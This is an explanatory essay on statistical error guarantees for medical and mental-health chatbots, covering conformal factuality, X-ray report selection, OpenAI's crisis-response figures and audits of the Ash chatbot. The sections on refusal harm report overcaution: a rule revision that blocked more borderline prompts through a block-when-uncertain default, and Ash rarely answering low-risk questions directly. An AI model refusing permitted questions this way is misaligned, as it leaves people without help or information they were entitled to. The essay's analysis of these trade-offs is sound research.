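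At a 90% target, filtering with the original confidence score kept only 24% of the model's claims on average. Cherian and colleagues raised this to 39% by training a weighted combination of four scores. For one question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, filtering at the 90% target removed nearly the whole answer.

The target can also vary by question. For each question, the system estimates the level at which it can keep at least 70% of the claims, then reports that level with the answer as the probability that it contains no unsupported claim. The vaccine answer kept almost all of its content at a level of 63%. The reported levels ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the measured rates on the test questions. For example, among answers marked between 70% and 75%, about 70% to 75% contained no unsupported claim.

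An answer with an accurate 63% chance that all its claims are supported is more informative than an unexplained answer, but more than a third of such answers contain at least one unsupported claim. The percentage might be useful to a doctor who can check the answer, but a patient can't tell which claim to doubt.

The method can also make the guarantee hold for specific groups, such as medical topics, if they are chosen before calibration. This partly addresses the problem of hidden groups. The system typically keeps fewer claims on topics where the model is less accurate.

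### Accepting some X-ray reports and rejecting others

Hospitals may prefer to leave a report unedited and decide only whether to trust it. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) selects which model-written chest X-ray reports to accept and leaves the rest for human experts. It guarantees a limit on the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted reports that fail a chosen standard.

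The method first trains a small model to predict whether a report will meet the standard. It then compares each new report with calibration reports that are known to have failed:

p = (1 + number of failed calibration reports with at least as high a predicted score) / (number of calibration reports + 1)

A low p means that few failed reports looked as good as the new one. The system sorts the m new reports by p, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p is at most αk/m, and accepts the k reports with the lowest p.

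Suppose there are 199 calibration reports and 100 new ones, and α is 10%. To accept 40 new reports, the 40th smallest p-value must be at most 4%, or 8/200. So at most seven of the calibration reports that failed the standard can have a predicted score as high as the 40th new report's. On average, no more than a tenth of the accepted reports should then fail.

The error rate in a single batch can be much higher than the false discovery rate, which counts a batch with no accepted reports as having no errors. For example, a system that accepted nothing in nine batches out of ten and was wrong about half the reports it accepted in the tenth would have a false discovery rate of 5%. This is an extreme case, but it shows why a hospital with one batch a day should also look at the error rate on days when the system accepts something.

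Gui and colleagues report that the false discovery rate, averaged over 500 runs, stayed at or below its target. They found that 500 reference reports were enough for useful selection, with about 150 of them used for calibration. The method accepted a smaller share of good reports than of good answers in their trivia experiments, partly because the report-writing model was weaker.

The standard was lenient. A program called CheXbert reads a report and marks 14 labels, such as pneumonia or fracture. A generated report passed if at least 12 labels matched those from a radiologist's report on the same image. One of the labels is "no finding", so a report that calls an image normal when the patient has a collapsed lung and nothing else would get only two labels wrong and pass.

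### What radiologists thought of the standard

Gui and colleagues noted that CheXbert and human evaluators can disagree, and suggested using human labels. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, collected such labels. Radiologists compared 970 generated reports, ten for each of 97 X-ray studies, with the images. A report was acceptable if it was correct on every finding they judged clinically relevant.

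They accepted 39.4% of the generated reports. A common score based on CheXbert's positive labels had a correlation of −0.13 with their judgements (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.09). That score uses a different rule from the 12-label match, so the result doesn't directly measure the errors in Conformal Alignment, but both rules depend on CheXbert and the same kind of reference report.

The radiologists also rejected 30 of the 97 reference reports, which other radiologists had written. A model that reproduced every reference report exactly would get a perfect CheXbert score, but radiologists would still reject about 31% of its reports.

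Kontogeorgis and colleagues then tested two methods, SCOPE-Gen and CLM, that show a radiologist several reports and are designed to guarantee that at least one is acceptable in a target share of studies. They calibrated both methods on CheXbert's labels and checked the results against the radiologists' labels. With a target of 70%, SCOPE-Gen showed about five of the ten reports and included an acceptable one in 67% to 68% of the studies. CLM reached 75% to 76% but showed nearly all ten.

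How close the result came to the target depended on how much overlap with the reference the researchers required. With a target of 55%, SCOPE-Gen covered 53% to 54% of the studies at an overlap score of 0.4 and 70% to 71% at 0.6. No theorem establishes which cut-off corresponds to a radiologist's judgement. In one setting, CLM showed all ten reports but covered only 77% of the studies. Calibration cannot fix this, because the model had not written an acceptable report for the remaining 23%.

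Calibrating on the radiologists' labels removes the mismatch but leaves less data. With 77 labelled studies and a 70% target, the more stable version of SCOPE-Gen showed 8.6 of the ten reports on average, and a radiologist would probably write a new report faster than read that many.

| Work | What the guarantee limits | Labelled cases | Who or what labelled them | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | Answers with any unsupported claim | 50 per data set | The researchers | Half the claims in biographies, at 80% |
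| Cherian and colleagues | Answers with any unsupported claim | 2,354 for calibration | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61% to 76% of claims, at 90% |
| Gui and colleagues | Expected share of accepted reports that fail | About 150 of 500 for calibration | CheXbert | Rejected reports go to experts |
| Kontogeorgis and colleagues | Studies with no acceptable report shown | 77 for calibration | Radiologists | Nearly nine reports to read, at 70% |

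*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) extends these methods to a narrower task, extracting medical terms from drug labels and radiology reports. It limits the expected share of extracted terms that are wrong. The models were underconfident on drug labels and overconfident on radiology reports, so a threshold set on one kind of document would not suit the other. The radiology test used only 100 reports, so it gives little evidence about rare categories.

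*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) deals with systems in which several models discuss a medical question before voting. The models can agree on a wrong answer by repeating each other's mistake, so the method examines how they reached agreement and looks for counter-evidence even when the vote is unanimous. It then uses the procedure from *Learn then Test* to decide when to abstain.

### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

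Developers of general chatbots mostly publish a different kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5 that the company released on October 3, 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The table shows the company's estimate of how common sensitive conversations are, and how often an automatic grader rated responses to difficult test cases as compliant with the company's rules.

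| Topic | Weekly users | Messages | Compliant, earlier GPT-5 | Compliant, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

The prevalence figures for severe symptoms cover only psychosis and mania, but the test cases for that topic were broader. Each automated test had "more than 1,000" cases. OpenAI gives no confidence intervals and no threshold the model had to meet.

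The suicide and self-harm result can still support a rough bound. If the test had exactly 1,000 independent cases and 90 responses failed, the exact binomial upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10.6% at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to cases like those in the test and to failures as defined by the automatic grader. OpenAI chose the cases because they were likely to produce bad responses, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower, but we can't tell from the test how much lower.

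OpenAI estimates that the update reduced non-compliant responses about suicide and self-harm in ordinary use by 65%, which could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, for example, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI also had clinicians compare the new model with the older GPT-4o, and they found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesired responses on this topic (n = 630). The sample sizes for the three topics are 677, 630 and 507, which add up to the "more than 1,800" responses that clinicians reviewed in total. If these include responses from both models, each model's sample was smaller than the stated n.

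Only 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, so a direct test on real traffic would need about 600,000 randomly chosen messages to find 299 such messages, the minimum for a 1% limit on the failure rate for that group. A limit on the overall failure rate would hardly protect these users. Failing on every such message would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate, but at 2.5 billion messages a day it would mean 1.25 million failures a day.

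### A mental-health chatbot in real use

The closest thing to a published bound on real crisis conversations is for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. For *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company, had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and Ash gave crisis resources in all six. The researchers used the rule of three to put the failure rate at no more than 0.50%.

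That figure is the share of all conversations in which a user was at risk and got no resources. A user at risk would care more about the failure rate among people at risk, but the evidence for that rate is only six conversations. With no failures in six, the rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. To lower that bound to 1%, clinicians would need 299 conversations with users at risk and no failures, which would take about 30,000 random conversations to find.

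A larger audit used an automatic judge to search 20,000 conversations. The judge flagged 800, of which Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught 456. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash gave crisis resources in 77 of these and failed to in three, all about self-harm. Stamatis and colleagues report this as 3 failures in 800, or 0.38%. Excluding the 264 conversations in which clinicians found no risk, the rate is 3 in 536, or about 0.56%. Neither rate includes cases that the judge missed.

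The judge found all six risky conversations in the random sample, but six cases are little evidence of how well it handles rare or unusual wording. One user had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and the safety classifier did not flag later messages written only in that code. OpenAI also says that risk that becomes clear only over time is difficult to recognise, since the signals can be spread across many messages.

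A perfect score on a small test is even weaker evidence. *Copewell* (2026) reports that another wellness system recognised all 30 crisis scenarios in a test. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real crises, the system's true miss rate could be as high as 9.5%, and test scenarios are unlikely to include every way people describe a crisis.

### When not answering does harm

Conformal factuality treats an empty answer as correct, since it contains no false claim. Cherian and colleagues likewise assume that an empty answer causes no loss. Their proofs rely on this assumption because it ensures that some threshold is always strict enough. If an empty answer can cause harm, there may be no safe threshold.

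If someone with crushing chest pain asks a chatbot whether to wait until morning, it should tell them to call an ambulance. A refusal may delay that call. Suppose 1% of the messages a hospital receives are urgent, and its filter gives no useful reply to 60% of those urgent messages. If the hospital counts these cases as failures, they use up 0.6 percentage points of a 1% risk limit, leaving 0.4 points for wrong answers.

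A system can also become more cautious without anyone intending it. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes safety rules that clinicians helped write for a mental-health chatbot. On a set of 500 borderline prompts meant to reveal excessive refusal, one revision raised the share of blocked prompts from 6% to 16%. The clinicians' rule changes accounted for 6 of the 50 extra blocks. Most of the rest came from rewording the prompt that extracts facts from the conversation, combined with a default of blocking when the system is uncertain.

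Ash shows the same trade-off between kinds of question. On suicide-related questions that clinicians rated as high risk, it never gave a direct answer, while GPT-5.1 did so 79% of the time. On questions they rated as very low risk, Ash answered directly only about 5% of the time, while three GPT-5 models always did. An indirect reply can be good care if it asks why the person wants to know, but it can also leave a worried friend without basic information. A count of harmful answers would reflect the benefit of this caution but miss that drawback.

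These studies measure how often systems refuse or avoid a question, not what happened to the people who asked. A safety test can count harm from refusals only if clinicians label the refusals too.

### When experts disagree

The clinicians in OpenAI's review agreed on whether a response was undesirable in 71% to 77% of cases. This limits what any guarantee can establish, because whenever two clinicians disagree about a response, one of them considers it undesirable. If they disagree on 26% of responses, their two rates of undesirable responses must add up to at least 26%, so at least one of them would put the rate at 13% or more.

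If two clinicians each find at most 1% of responses unsafe, they must agree on at least 98% of them. OpenAI's cases were deliberately difficult and included responses from older models, so agreement would probably be higher on routine questions. But a developer who reports a 1% limit on difficult conversations should say whose judgement it is based on, since a second clinician could find many more responses unsafe.

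The developer has to choose a rule for combining the labels. If a response counts as unsafe when either of two clinicians objects, the measured risk goes up and more models fail. A majority vote among three hides cases in which only one specialist noticed a danger. The choice of rule can affect the result more than δ does, and the developer should make it before seeing the labels.

Raters agree more easily on whether a conversation involves a crisis. In the Ash audit, clinicians agreed 97% of the time on whether a conversation involved suicide or self-harm. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three AI judges gave the same verdict on whether a crisis was present for 93% of 3,000 items, but they disagreed much more about how well the chatbot had handled it.

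Even a simple guarantee, such as that every user in a crisis gets a helpline number, can be a poor measure of care, because a cold reply counts as a success if it includes the number. In one of Ash's three recorded failures, the chatbot gave no number, but the user later wrote that the conversation had made the urge to self-harm go away.

A machine grader may also apply even a simple rule unreliably. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, a language model judge marked 55 of 65 replies as needing crisis resources, although all 65 already contained them. When asked only whether a resource was present, the same model found one in 54 of those 55. The judge gave identical verdicts in three repeated runs, so checking its consistency would not have revealed the error.

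### When errors differ in severity

A guarantee that at most 10% of answers contain an unsupported claim counts a wrong publication date the same as a wrong dose. If one in 50 of the answers with unsupported claims is dangerous, patients get a dangerous answer up to 0.2% of the time, but the same guarantee allows up to 5% if half of them are dangerous.

The radiology results suggest that the label should reflect how severe an error is. Kontogeorgis and colleagues compared 14 automatic scores and found that GREEN, which counts clinically significant errors and discounts minor ones, agreed best with radiologists' judgements, with a correlation of 0.70. CheXbert, by contrast, counts missing a collapsed lung and inventing a minor bone change as one error each.

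The seriousness of an error also depends on the reader. For biographies, Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per answer because allowing none would have removed too much of the answer. They suggest that a similar allowance might suit a request for approved drugs that could be repurposed against COVID-19. A researcher who plans to test every drug on the list loses some time on a false entry, but a patient who takes a wrongly listed drug could be hurt.

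If a clinic sets separate limits of 5% for minor errors and 0.1% for dangerous ones, it needs 59 labelled answers with no minor errors to show with 95% confidence that it meets the first limit, and 2,995 with no dangerous errors to show that it meets the second. Nearly all of the labelling is therefore needed for the rare, severe errors, which are also the ones a language model is least suited to grade alone.

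### Legal advice

Papers in this area commonly use legal work as an example but much less often test their methods on it. Mohri and Hashimoto mention law as a field that needs known error rates, and Cherian and colleagues describe it as a promising use for language models, but neither paper tests its method on legal questions.

Conformal factuality would need care with legal questions. A claim that a tenant has 30 days to appeal can be true in one jurisdiction and false in another, so labellers need to know where the user lives. Deleting an uncertain claim can remove the exception that decides the case. When a law changes, some answers that were correct during calibration become wrong, even if users keep asking the same questions. The developer then has to relabel the affected answers and recalibrate.

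Two lawyers can also disagree about an unsettled question without either being wrong. A developer could limit a guarantee to facts with a clear source, such as whether a cited case exists or a filing deadline is correct. That would be narrower than a guarantee of good advice, but two lawyers checking it would usually agree.

### Who chooses the limits

The methods work with any α and δ, but the mathematics doesn't determine who should choose them. A vendor has a reason to prefer loose limits, because more of its models will pass. Choosing α means deciding how much harm is acceptable, so in a hospital the people responsible for patients should choose it, ideally together with patients. A statistician can explain how many labels each choice of δ requires.

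Such a decision needs evidence about refusals as well as harmful answers. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, the clinicians kept the default of blocking when uncertain after the team showed them how many extra prompts it would stop. Others might have decided differently.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined beforehand. This resembles a risk limit fixed in advance, but the clause sets no number and does not mention a confidence level. A developer could arguably comply with a measured rate just below the threshold, without allowing for sampling error. Medical-device rules or later AI laws may require an explicit statistical bound, so a developer has to check the current official texts for each product and country.

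A hospital can ask a vendor for more than the law requires. Their contract could specify α and δ, which clinicians will label the responses, how to count refusals and which changes require a new test.
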